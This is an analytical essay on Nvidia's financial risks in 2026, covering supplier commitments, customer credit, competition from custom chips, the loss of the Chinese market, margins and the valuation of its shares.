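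Memory is probably the easiest part to reuse or resell, because other companies need it and Nvidia can put some of it into later products. Nvidia can also switch reserved factory capacity to a newer chip. Parts built for one chip are much harder to reuse or resell, as Cisco found. Even memory would sell for less in an AI slump, since AI companies are among its largest buyers and would all be cutting their orders.

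The H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, shows how quickly such losses can arise. The American government restricted exports of the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold H20s and the parts it had agreed to buy for them. That charge came from one product in one country, while the rest of Nvidia's business was booming. A general fall in demand would simultaneously affect everything Nvidia had ordered from its suppliers.

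### Could Nvidia afford the losses?

The table compares Nvidia's obligations with those of the telecom suppliers. Lucent's and Cisco's revenue and profit are for fiscal 2000. Nvidia's are for the four quarters to October 2026, beginning with the $68.1 billion quarter that Nvidia (2026) reported in February. Over those four quarters, Nvidia's revenue totals about $362 billion and its net income about $226 billion.

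| Company and sum | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Years of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent: loans and guarantees promised to customers, 2000 | $8.1 billion | 24% | 6.6 |
| Nvidia: customer guarantees, October 2026 | $118 billion | 33% | 0.5 |
| Cisco: inventory written off, 2001 | $2.25 billion | 12% | 0.8 |
| Nvidia: supply commitments, October 2026 | $390 billion | 108% | 1.7 |

Relative to revenue, Nvidia has guaranteed more than Lucent had promised its customers, but relative to profit it has guaranteed much less. Lucent's promises equaled more than six years of its profit, and it was already borrowing heavily. If Nvidia had to pay its guarantees in full, it would lose about six months' profit at the 2026 rate.

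Cisco's $2.25 billion was a loss, whereas Nvidia's $390 billion is the total it has agreed to buy, most of which it will probably use. To match Cisco's loss relative to revenue, Nvidia would have to write off about $43 billion, or 11% of its commitments. To match it relative to profit, Nvidia would have to write off nearly half of them.

Nvidia has less spare cash than you would expect from its profits. It made $118 billion in the half-year to July 2026, but its operations brought in only $74 billion in cash, because some of the profit was gains on shares and customers had not yet paid for everything they received. It spent $42 billion on other companies' shares and $45 billion on dividends and buying back its own shares. It also borrowed $25 billion, and ended July with $57 billion in cash and bonds against $33 billion of debt. In the following quarter it returned another $28.1 billion to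 shareholders, but it can stop the buybacks at any time, which would free tens of billions of dollars a year.

A slump would shrink the profits Nvidia would need to absorb its losses. Suppose its revenue falls to half the October 2026 rate, or about $232 billion a year, its gross margin drops to 60% and its other running costs stay the same. It would still earn about $102 billion a year before tax. Writing off a tenth of its supply commitments would reduce that to $63 billion, and writing off a third would turn it into a $28 billion loss. Nvidia would probably survive either outcome, but shareholders who had bought at a price that assumed 75% growth would do very badly.

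Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, but that total isn't a useful measure of this risk. Nvidia will have to pay much of it whatever happens, and will get useful parts in return, while other payments depend on somebody defaulting. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia could be left with unwanted parts, unsold AI cloud capacity and shares worth less than it paid, all at the same time as its customers became more likely to default.

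### Does the credit create sales or bring them forward?

Nvidia argues that its help lets AI clouds and developers with weak credit build now what they would otherwise build later. In *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar's analysts were pleased with Nvidia's explanation of its commitments and guarantees. They noted Nvidia's forecast that five American hyperscalers would spend $1.3 trillion on AI in 2027, well above the $1 trillion they thought the market expected.

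The shortage of chips supports Nvidia's case. Nvidia could not make enough to meet demand in 2026, so helping one customer mostly changed who got the chips rather than how many it sold. Hyperscalers, which bought more than half of its data centre products, don't need its guarantees. But a shortage can depend on credit. Lucent's customers also wanted more equipment for as long as they could borrow.

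Sceptics see signs that Nvidia is loosening payment terms to keep sales growing. Its customers took 60 days to pay in the July 2026 quarter, up from 45, while sales to hyperscalers grew more slowly than sales to everyone else (Tunguz, 2026). Tunguz concludes that Nvidia was extending credit to the other buyers, who made up for the slower growth in hyperscaler sales. That doesn't fit Nvidia's explanation, which is that the longer terms, from 90 days up to a year, went to customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Such customers will almost certainly pay, but it is still a little worrying that some of the financially strongest buyers want up to a year to do so.

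In November 2026 Kress said that Nvidia would remain selective about future financing, and that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). Tunguz, in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, treats her statements as a tightening of terms and links it to a slight fall, in the October quarter, in the share of data centre sales going to customers other than hyperscalers. The fall is weak evidence that these customers' purchases depend on Nvidia's credit, because sales to them still grew by 18% in the quarter, and the quarter ended more than three weeks before Kress spoke.

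A better test would be what happens to orders and to rents for AI chips if Nvidia cuts back its support. If rents stay high and AI clouds can borrow elsewhere to keep buying, Nvidia's credit was only speeding up their purchases. If rents stay high and their existing chips are fully rented out, but their orders collapse, they had sound businesses but could not raise money without Nvidia. If orders and rents both fall, the credit was probably paying for computing that too few people wanted.

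Nvidia has started to bring in other lenders. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors who aim to provide more than $500 billion for AI data centres over time and to judge the risks for themselves. Nvidia may cover part of the loss on some projects if the equipment ends up worth less than expected. The more often lenders insist on that protection, the less confidence they have in the chips as collateral.

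Nvidia's obligation under its $36 billion of agreements with AI clouds shrinks when outside customers rent the capacity. A steady fall in that obligation would also suggest that demand is real, unless it fell because Nvidia was using the computing itself. The most direct evidence would be financial accounts showing that AI developers pay for the computing they rent with revenue from their own customers.

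Even credit that only brings purchases forward can hurt Nvidia later. Suppose a customer would have bought $10 billion of chips a year for four years, but with Nvidia's help buys $20 billion a year for two years and then stops. It buys the same amount in total and pays for all of it. But if Nvidia took $20 billion a year as the normal rate and ordered parts to match, it would be left with the same kind of surplus as Cisco.

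## If demand lasts, will it still go to Nvidia?

Nvidia will probably keep the largest share of AI computing for several years, because small customers have few practical alternatives and large ones can't get enough chips from any supplier. But its high margins give the biggest buyers a strong reason to make their own chips, and Google already gets most of its AI computing that way. Rivals could also force Nvidia to cut prices, so it might earn much less even if it kept nearly all its customers.

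### What protects Nvidia

Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's protection has always been the systems, software and supply chain around its chip, not the chip itself. CUDA is the oldest part of that protection. Most AI developers write their programs with general tools, which pass each calculation to a small routine tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia and outside programmers have written these routines in CUDA since 2007. A developer who moves to another chip needs new versions, some of which will be slower, missing or subtly wrong.

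Whether moving off CUDA is worthwhile depends on the size of a company's computing bill. Suppose the move takes 50 engineers, who cost $25 million a year, and cuts the bill by 30%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing saves $300 million, but one that spends $50 million saves only $15 million, which is less than the engineers cost. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to ordinary companies, governments and small AI clouds much better than its sales to hyperscalers. Huang said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers outside the hyperscalers don't buy custom chips and need somebody to build them a complete system.

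Networking matters most in training, because after each step all the chips wait for the slowest. Suppose a step takes one second, of which the chips spend 0.8 seconds calculating and 0.2 seconds waiting for data. A rival chip that calculates twice as fast but uses the same network finishes the step in 0.6 seconds, so it does only 67% more work in the same time. Nvidia's NVLink connections let the 72 GPUs in a rack work almost as one chip. The need for a comparable network is a serious obstacle for a new chip company, but not for Google, which can link 9,216 of its seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs into a single system.

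Nvidia also releases new products every year. It plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A rival that starts a design today has to beat whatever Nvidia is selling when the design is ready, perhaps two years later. Suppose the rival aims to provide computing for 40% less than Nvidia charges now. If Nvidia keeps improving at 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, Nvidia's computing will cost 55% less by then, and the rival's will be a third more expensive.

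Even a rival that designs a better chip gains little if it can't get enough of them made. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including Google's, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory those chips need. Nvidia's supply commitments give it an early claim on both manufacturing capacity and memory, and Kerravala reports that some of its agreements run to the end of the decade. This protection is temporary because it depends on the shortage, and hyperscalers can reserve capacity too.

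### What a buyer saves by designing its own chip

Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to make. Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Suppose a hyperscaler can buy Nvidia chips for $35,000 each or have its own made for $13,000 each. About half of the $13,000 covers production, and the rest goes to a partner such as Broadcom, which turns the hyperscaler's plans into a finished chip. Suppose also that designing the chip and writing its software costs $2 billion, no matter how many are made.

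| Nvidia chips replaced | Saving if the custom chip is as good | Saving if two custom chips replace one of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −$0.9 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 100,000 | $0.2 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $20 billion | $7 billion |

A custom chip project breaks even at about 91,000 chips if the chip is as good as Nvidia's, and at about 222,000 if it is half as good. Memory has become more expensive since Epoch AI made its estimate, and the design cost is only an assumption. But even if the design cost $5 billion, a buyer of a million chips would save a lot, while a buyer of 50,000 would lose money.

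Large buyers may have no other way to pay less. Kress told analysts in November 2026 that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and allocates scarce chips based on which customers have buildings and money ready (刘蕊, 2026, *英伟达财报电话会*). If so, a hyperscaler gets no discount for its size.

The table leaves out the cost of buildings, cooling and power equipment. Huang estimated in August 2026 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $60 billion, of which $40 billion could go to Nvidia if the customer chose Vera Rubin. Nvidia's share was about $25 billion with Blackwell and $18 billion with the earlier Hopper generation. If custom hardware cost $20 billion instead of $40 billion, the whole data centre would cost $40 billion, a third less. The buyer would gain only if the custom chips did more than two-thirds as much work with the same electricity.

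A buyer short of electricity has another reason to pay for Nvidia's chips. If those chips do more work per gigawatt, they bring in more revenue from a site the buyer may be unable to expand. This helps explain how Nvidia could increase its own revenue per gigawatt so much. When power becomes easier to get, buyers will care more about chip prices.

### The alternatives in 2026

Google's TPUs are the most successful custom chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, more than any other company, and that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's share. TPUs therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world total. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, which would make Google's TPUs equivalent to roughly 2.8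 million H100s.

Google announced separate training and inference chips for its eighth generation. According to the broker GO Markets, the training system has nearly three times the computing power of the Ironwood version and does twice as much work per unit of electricity.

Google is also becoming a direct competitor to Nvidia. For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI (2026) noted the following April that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Some of Google's competitors may hesitate to depend on Google for chips, which gives Nvidia an advantage because Nvidia has no large public cloud.

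Amazon also uses Trainium on a large scale. In October 2025 it opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses. When Amazon launched Trainium2 servers in late 2024, it claimed they offered 30–40% better value than its servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The comparison is Amazon's own, and Nvidia has released two generations of chips since.

Amazon still wants Nvidia's chips. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would install another two million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $33,000 to $42,000 for each Blackwell GPU in a rack, two million would cost $66–84 billion. Amazon could save a lot of money by using its own Trainium chips instead, so it must either doubt that they can do all the work or be unable to get enough of them. Its cloud customers may also ask for Nvidia's chips because their software runs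 on CUDA.

Broadcom also helps companies other than Google design chips. In October 2025, it and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of custom chips. On the August 2026 call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. OpenAI had just claimed that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips handle only inference, for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's can do every kind of AI work anywhere. Jalapeño may fit that description, but Dilmegani's *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* describes TPUs and Trainium as suitable for both training and inference.

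AMD is Nvidia's main rival in selling general-purpose GPUs to any buyer. Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's AI chip sales to Meta and Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for a cent each if the project met its targets. That AMD had to offer this stake to win OpenAI as a customer suggests that it is hard to compete with Nvidia on the chip alone.

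In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* still described OpenAI as using mainly Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia come to about 12 gigawatts. If OpenAI built all of that and everything it announced with Broadcom and AMD, Nvidia would supply 43% of the total. Plans on this scale often change, and Nvidia has already abandoned a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Still, the plans show that even a close partner of Nvidia wants other suppliers.

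### How much of the market does Nvidia have?

Nvidia supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supplied most of the rest, according to *Global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. The website TheCCPress cites a 2025 estimate that Nvidia supplied about 92% of AI chips for data centres.

The higher estimate includes only some custom chips. If Nvidia provides 60 units of computing, AMD provides 5, and hyperscalers make 35 for themselves, Nvidia has 60% of all the computing but 92% of what chipmakers sell to other companies. The higher figure fairly measures Nvidia's lead over AMD, but the lower one is more useful for judging whether Nvidia will keep the demand for AI computing, because it counts the sales Nvidia has already lost to its own customers.

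Custom chips could take a much larger share of the market. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Google relied mainly on Nvidia. If the other four got three-quarters of their computing from custom chips, as Google does, Nvidia's share would fall to about 47%, even if everyone else bought only from Nvidia. With the same total demand, Nvidia would lose more than a fifth of its sales.

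That hasn't shown up in Nvidia's results yet. Its sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70% in the year to October 2026, roughly in line with the average growth in the four largest buyers' capital expenditure since 2024. TheCCPress reports that Bank of America expects Nvidia's share of the AI data centre market to fall to about 75% by 2030. If its share is 92% now, that fall would reduce its sales by 18% in a market that had stopped growing, but its sales would still rise by 63% if the market doubled.

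### Why the gross margin is falling

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and then recover to 72–73% in the following year. Kress blamed memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and were still rising. Nvidia has raised its own prices, but the increases take effect only in the quarter that begins on 1 February 2027, so it must absorb more of the cost until then. Morningstar called the lower forecast the only blemish on the August results.

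Nvidia forecast sales of $130 billion for the January quarter, which has an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Those goods would cost Nvidia about $33 billion at the October quarter's gross margin, but about $37 billion at 71.5%. The extra $4 billion or so is large, but Nvidia's gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to $93 billion.

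Nvidia's margin can fall even if it earns just as much on each chip. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a margin of 75%. If memory then adds $2,000 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $30,000 on the chip, but its margin falls to 71.4%. It would have to charge $48,000 to keep the margin at 75%. Nvidia's forecast of a 72–73% margin after its price rises therefore suggests that customers will cover most or all of the extra memory cost but won't pay the usual markup on it.

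So the forecast is weak evidence that competition is hurting Nvidia. The evidence would be stronger if memory prices fell and the margin stayed low. 刘蕊 reports that in November Kress did not rule out changing prices in response to competitors.

Price competition would hurt Nvidia much more than expensive memory would. If rivals forced its gross margin on the chip that costs $10,000 to make down from 75% to 50%, the price would fall from $40,000 to $20,000. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips, it would lose half its revenue and two-thirds of its gross profit.

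### Are Nvidia's suppliers gaining instead?

*Nvidia Lost $1 Trillion In Market Value In Less Than Two Months* (Greenbaum, 2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares between mid-May and early July 2026 to investors moving their money to memory makers.

Kress argued that memory is expensive because of the same demand that is increasing Nvidia's sales. That is true, but the companies that control the scarcest part can take a larger share of the money. For several years the scarcest part was Nvidia's GPU. By late 2026 memory was scarce as well, and Nvidia had to accept a lower margin to get it.

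Nvidia still keeps most of the profit. Its expected gross profit for the January quarter is about two and a half times what it will pay for everything that goes into its products, and memory is only part of that cost. But suppliers have room to raise prices. If they doubled them, the cost of a B200 would rise from $6,400 to $12,800, and Nvidia's margin on a $35,000 sale would drop from 82% to 63%.

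Memory makers will probably find it harder than TSMC to keep profits high. Buyers can switch between three suppliers of similar memory, and high prices have repeatedly led the memory industry to build too many factories. TSMC has no close rival for the most advanced chips. It also manufactures for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so it gets paid whichever of them wins. In that respect TSMC fits the picks-and-shovels argument better than Nvidia, though it would suffer just as much if demand for AI computing fell.

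### The lost Chinese market

The American government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions that the rules allowed, and the government banned those a year later. Nvidia then made the even weaker H20, until the government restricted that too in April 2025. Despite the limits, China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data centre sales between the first and second bans and about 13% in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

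The government later allowed some sales of the H20, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter to October 2025. VectorShift's summary of the results attributes this to geopolitics and stronger competition from Chinese chips. In the quarter to July 2026, American licences let Nvidia sell some Hopper chips in China, but these sales made up less than 1% of data centre revenue and earned below-average margins. Nvidia's forecasts for the January quarter and the following year include no data centre computing sales in China.

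Huang estimated in late 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year. If China still made up 13% of data centre sales, Nvidia would have sold about $16 billion there in the October 2026 quarter, or $64 billion a year. But it has lost much less than that so far, because most of the advanced chips it would have sent to China went to other customers instead. In August 2026 Nvidia said that customers outside China wanted enough chips for sales to double the next year, but that it could supply only enough for 70% growth.

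The loss will matter more when supply catches up with demand and Nvidia needs new customers. By then Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will have sold chips at home for years with little competition from Nvidia, and Chinese programmers will have adapted their software to them. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China as of April 2026. American controls keep Huawei from using TSMC, so it may struggle to make enough chips for export. If Huawei can make enough, Nvidia could face a new competitor in countries where it sells freely today.

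American rules may also reduce Nvidia's sales outside China. A draft rule from late 2026 would limit Chinese cloud companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia forecasts zero sales in China, but it could still lose sales under this rule because the data centres are in other countries.

### Could AI make it easier to leave Nvidia?

AI is beginning to help design the chips that compete with Nvidia's. AMD has sent a GPU design that includes changes suggested by OpenAI's models for manufacturing. OpenAI reported improvements of up to 14% in power use, performance and chip area, according to EconoTimes. That is small compared with a normal year of progress in AI chips, and Nvidia's engineers use AI too. Lower design costs may matter more. If AI halved the $2 billion cost in the earlier example, a custom chip as good as Nvidia's would break even at about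 45,000 chips instead of 91,000, and more companies could afford to make one.

Coding agents could weaken CUDA in a similar way. They are well suited to rewriting a routine for another chip because they can automatically check the new version's answers against the original's and measure its speed. If agents cut the cost of moving a company's software from $25 million a year to $5 million, the company that spends $50 million on computing would save $15 million by moving, three times the cost of the move. CUDA now best protects Nvidia's sales to companies of that size, which custom chips have barely affected, so cheaper rewriting would open those sales to competition.

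## What does Nvidia's share price assume?

On 4 December 2026 Nvidia's shares closed at about $139, which valued the company at roughly $3.35 trillion. To earn 10% a year on that price, a buyer would need Nvidia to meet its forecast of 75% growth in the next financial year and then sustain profit at about four-fifths of the resulting level permanently. Two months earlier, the share price was 70% higher.

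### Why Cisco's shareholders waited 25 years

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and a buyer who is right about the company can still lose money by paying too much. For example, if a company's shares cost 50 times its yearly profit, and the profit triples over ten years but investors then pay only 15 times profit, the shares will have fallen 10%. "Any company can be a good investment at the right price," said Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, in excessreturnspod's *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*.

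Investors who bought Cisco shares at their March 2000 peak waited more than 25 years for the price to recover. At that peak, Cisco was worth more than $500 billion, about 200 times its yearly profit. Its revenue peaked at $22.3 billion in the year to July 2001, fell to $18.9 billion, and passed its earlier peak in the year to July 2005. The shares did not close above their 2000 peak until 10 December 2025, when Cisco's revenue was three times its fiscal 2000 level and its profit nearly four times. A 2023 note from IBKR Campus, a broker's education site, put the wait at about 20 years, which is right only if you count the dividends Cisco began paying in 2011.

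Cisco's share price took until 2025 to return to its 2000 peak, mostly because the shares were so expensive in 2000. The inventory Cisco wrote off in 2001 cost it less than a year's profit, so it explains little of the delay. When the share price recovered, the whole company was still worth much less than in 2000, because buybacks had cut the number of shares by more than 40%.

Nvidia was about as expensive in mid-2023, when it was worth more than 200 times its profit for fiscal 2023, but its profit then grew much faster than its share price. At its peak in October 2026, it cost only about 22 times the yearly profit it was then earning. By 8 November it cost 13 times the profit analysts expected, but Duprey (2026) argued in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap* that a few shaky assumptions could quickly erase the apparent discount. Shares in an industry with booms and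 slumps often look cheapest just before profits fall, because investors already expect the fall. Nvidia's shareholders therefore risk paying an ordinary multiple of temporarily high profits.

### The fall and the rebound

In late August 2026 Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, compared with the 45% analysts had expected. The shares rose more than 7% when trading opened the next day, and the company's market value passed $5.4 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). The shares reached a record on 6 October and then fell for seven straight weeks, their longest losing run since July 2008.

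| Date in 2026 | Event | Market value at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Record close | About $5.7 trillion |
| 11 November | Last close before Jensen Huang resigned | About $4.2 trillion |
| 20 November | Seventh weekly loss | $3.03 trillion |
| 23 November | Huang returned | $3.98 trillion |
| 4 December | Nvidia missed a filing deadline, and OpenAI's sales disappointed | About $3.35 trillion |

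The 20 November figure comes from MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026), and the two figures above it are calculated from the losses MarketWatch reported.

Technology shares were already falling in early November. The Nasdaq index lost close to 6% on the Thursday after the American midterm elections, according to *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026). Huang's resignation on 12 November then sent Nvidia's shares down by as much as 14% during the day, though they closed only 4.3% lower, at $166.19.

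On 17 November Nvidia beat forecasts and raised its growth forecast to 75%, but the shares lost nearly 23% that week. They fell 14% on the Friday alone, after Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting, and closed at about $125, more than 47% below their October peak. The following Monday the board brought Huang back, under pressure from President Trump, and the shares rose by about 31%.

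### Which worries moved the price?

Nvidia's shares were falling on doubts about AI spending before Huang resigned. By then, the company had lost about $1.5 trillion of the $2.7 trillion in market value that it lost between its peak and 20 November. The scandal may account for a little of that earlier loss, since the board had opened its investigation on 8 November, after press reports. The Democrats' victory in the midterms also led investors to expect more political resistance to data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026).

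Nvidia lost another $1.2 trillion in the seven trading days from the resignation, and Huang's return restored about four-fifths of it in one day. This suggests most of the second loss came from worry about Nvidia's leadership. The two worries overlap, though. Mawson (2026), in *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*, quotes Charu Chanana of the investment platform Saxo, who said investors had feared that without Huang Nvidia would become more cautious about financing its customers. That would have reduced chip orders.

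The fall of 4 December looks different. Nvidia's shares lost 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would miss the deadline for its quarterly report. Shortly before the close, Broadcom and AMD were down by about as much and CoreWeave by 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia's delay doesn't readily explain those falls, but all four companies were exposed to OpenAI. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports.

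The questions about China concern chips that smugglers may have diverted there. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that Huang told senators Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them, but acknowledged that some had reached China. Nvidia's forecasts exclude data centre computing sales in China, but Nvidia would have recorded a smuggled chip as a sale to another country. Stricter enforcement could therefore reduce sales that the forecasts include. In December, Nvidia was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan.

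The accounting inquiry was in its early stages and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Nvidia admitted to "material weaknesses" in its financial controls because senior managers had not disclosed relationships as its rules require. It maintained that its published results were correct but told investors to stop relying on its auditor's report on those controls, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), thought the delay to the quarterly report was probably harmless and that investors would worry more about a correction to past results. All estimates of Nvidia's value start from its reported profit, so a large correction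 would undermine them.

Nvidia's share price is weak evidence of demand for AI chips. Nothing that happened on 23 November changed how many chips anyone needed, yet Nvidia's value rose by almost $1 trillion. Some of the selling was also unrelated to chip orders. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told MarketWatch that fund managers who had held Nvidia as a "safety stock" were selling it. Past falls in the share price have not reliably coincided with weaker sales, which slumped around the falls of 2018 and 2022 but kept growing after the DeepSeek scare of January 2025.

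OpenAI's flat sales are more informative because OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 and has promised to spend far more in later years. But two months is a short time, and its revenue was still more than double the rate of a year earlier.

### What the 75% forecast requires

If Nvidia meets its forecasts for the January 2027 quarter and for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, its revenue will rise from about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. EconoTimes reports that management attributed the higher fiscal 2028 forecast to rising demand and better support from suppliers.

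Nvidia would have to average $185 billion in revenue per quarter in fiscal 2028. It expects $130 billion in the January 2027 quarter, but that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the comparable figure is about $121 billion. From that base, revenue would have to grow by about 18% every quarter for a year, reaching about $234 billion in the final quarter. Nvidia has grown 18–20% in each of the last three quarters, but its forecast for the January quarter implies weekly sales only 4% higher than in the previous quarter. It would therefore need either to beat that forecast comfortably or to speed up again afterwards.

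In the October quarter, Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. It expects a lower gross margin next year, so 54 cents is a reasonable guess for fiscal 2028. That would make its profit for the year about $400 billion.

### What profits would justify the price?

Money that arrives later is worth less today. An investor who wants 10% a year will pay $100 now for $110 in a year's time, or for $121 in two years. In early December the American government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds, so a 10% return includes roughly five points for the risk of owning a share. If a company earns the same profit every year for ever, its value is simple to work out:

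value = yearly profit / required return

Nvidia's profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter equals $261 billion a year. On 20 November investors were paying 11.6 times that, or about $3.0 trillion. If profit stayed at that level forever, it would be worth $2.6 trillion. If it lasted two years and then fell by 60%, it would be worth $1.3 trillion, with $0.45 trillion from the first two years and $0.86 trillion from the years after.

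The table adds two paths in which Nvidia meets its forecast, and compares all four paths with the company's market value on two dates. The later market value is a closing price multiplied by about 24.2 billion shares. The closing price is calculated from the midday price in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026), and the share count is implied by the dividend total in *NVIDIA's $6 Billion Dividend* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

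| Yearly profit | Value at a 10% return | Compared with 20 November ($3.03 trillion) | Compared with 4 December ($3.35 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion for ever | $2.6 trillion | 14% lower | 22% lower |
| $261 billion for two years, then $104 billion | $1.3 trillion | 57% lower | 61% lower |
| $400 billion for ever | $4.0 trillion | 32% higher | 19% higher |
| $400 billion for two years, then $160 billion | $2.0 trillion | 33% lower | 40% lower |

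The last row matters most for the dispute over whether the boom is temporary. Nvidia could meet its forecast in full, repeat the result the year after, and still be worth 40% less than investors paid on 4 December. After two years of $400 billion profits, its profit would have to settle at about $320 billion a year to justify that price, which is more than its annual rate in October 2026. The two good years account for only about a fifth of the price. Investors can learn little about profits in the 2030s from strong quarterly results, which helps explain why those results didn't stop the shares from falling.

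Profit could drop by 60% without customers using any less AI computing, since slower growth or price competition might be enough.

These calculations assume a profit that never grows in dollars, which is too harsh because such a profit shrinks every year after inflation. American consumers expected prices to rise 3.5% over the following year. But the calculations are too generous in treating all profit as cash that belongs to shareholders, since Nvidia's operations have recently brought in much less cash than its reported profit.

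The required return matters as much as either. A permanent $400 billion a year is worth $5.0 trillion at 8% but $3.3 trillion at 12%, which is roughly the price on 4 December. Interest rates were rising in late 2026, and a rise in rates can push the shares down even if expectations for AI don't change.

### Why published valuations disagree

In *The Cost of Human Frailty*, Damodaran (2026) asked what Huang's departure meant for Nvidia's value and whether investors had overreacted. He valued the company at $4.8 trillion, or about $198 a share, according to *市值崩了2万亿，英伟达(NVDA.US)到底了吗* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. A former shareholder, he placed an order to buy the shares again near $140, about 30% below his estimate. They closed well below $140 the next day, so the order should have gone through.

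Before the share price fell in the autumn, Morningstar's analysts valued Nvidia at $280 a share, or about $6.8 trillion. Morningstar's *This onetime AI market darling is now surprisingly undervalued* puts this at 20 times fiscal 2028 earnings, which implies a profit of about $340 billion that year. That profit is lower than Nvidia's own forecast suggests, yet the valuation is twice the December share price. Over a decade, the analysts expect Nvidia's gross margin to slip only to the high 60s in percentage terms, and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after all running costs, to stay between the high 50s and the mid-60s.

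When Nvidia's value first passed $5 trillion in late 2025, Damodaran's *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* described a debate between "realists", who held that no business could support such a value, and "AI true believers". Around that time, he calculated that Nvidia would need about $590 billion of revenue by 2030 to justify a value of $4.3 trillion. He thought this plausible but warned that growing competition would put pressure on both growth and margins.

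Nvidia now expects its revenue to pass $590 billion two years early, but on 4 December its market value was about $1 trillion below what that revenue was supposed to justify. Higher interest rates and the scandal explain some of the gap. The rest suggests that investors now worry less about whether Nvidia can reach such sales and more about how long it can keep them, and at what margin. On $740 billion of revenue, an operating margin of 60% leaves $444 billion before tax, while 40% leaves $296 billion. Morningstar's estimate depends on the margin staying near 60% for ten years, while customers that together buy more than half of Nvidia's data centre products are trying to reduce it.
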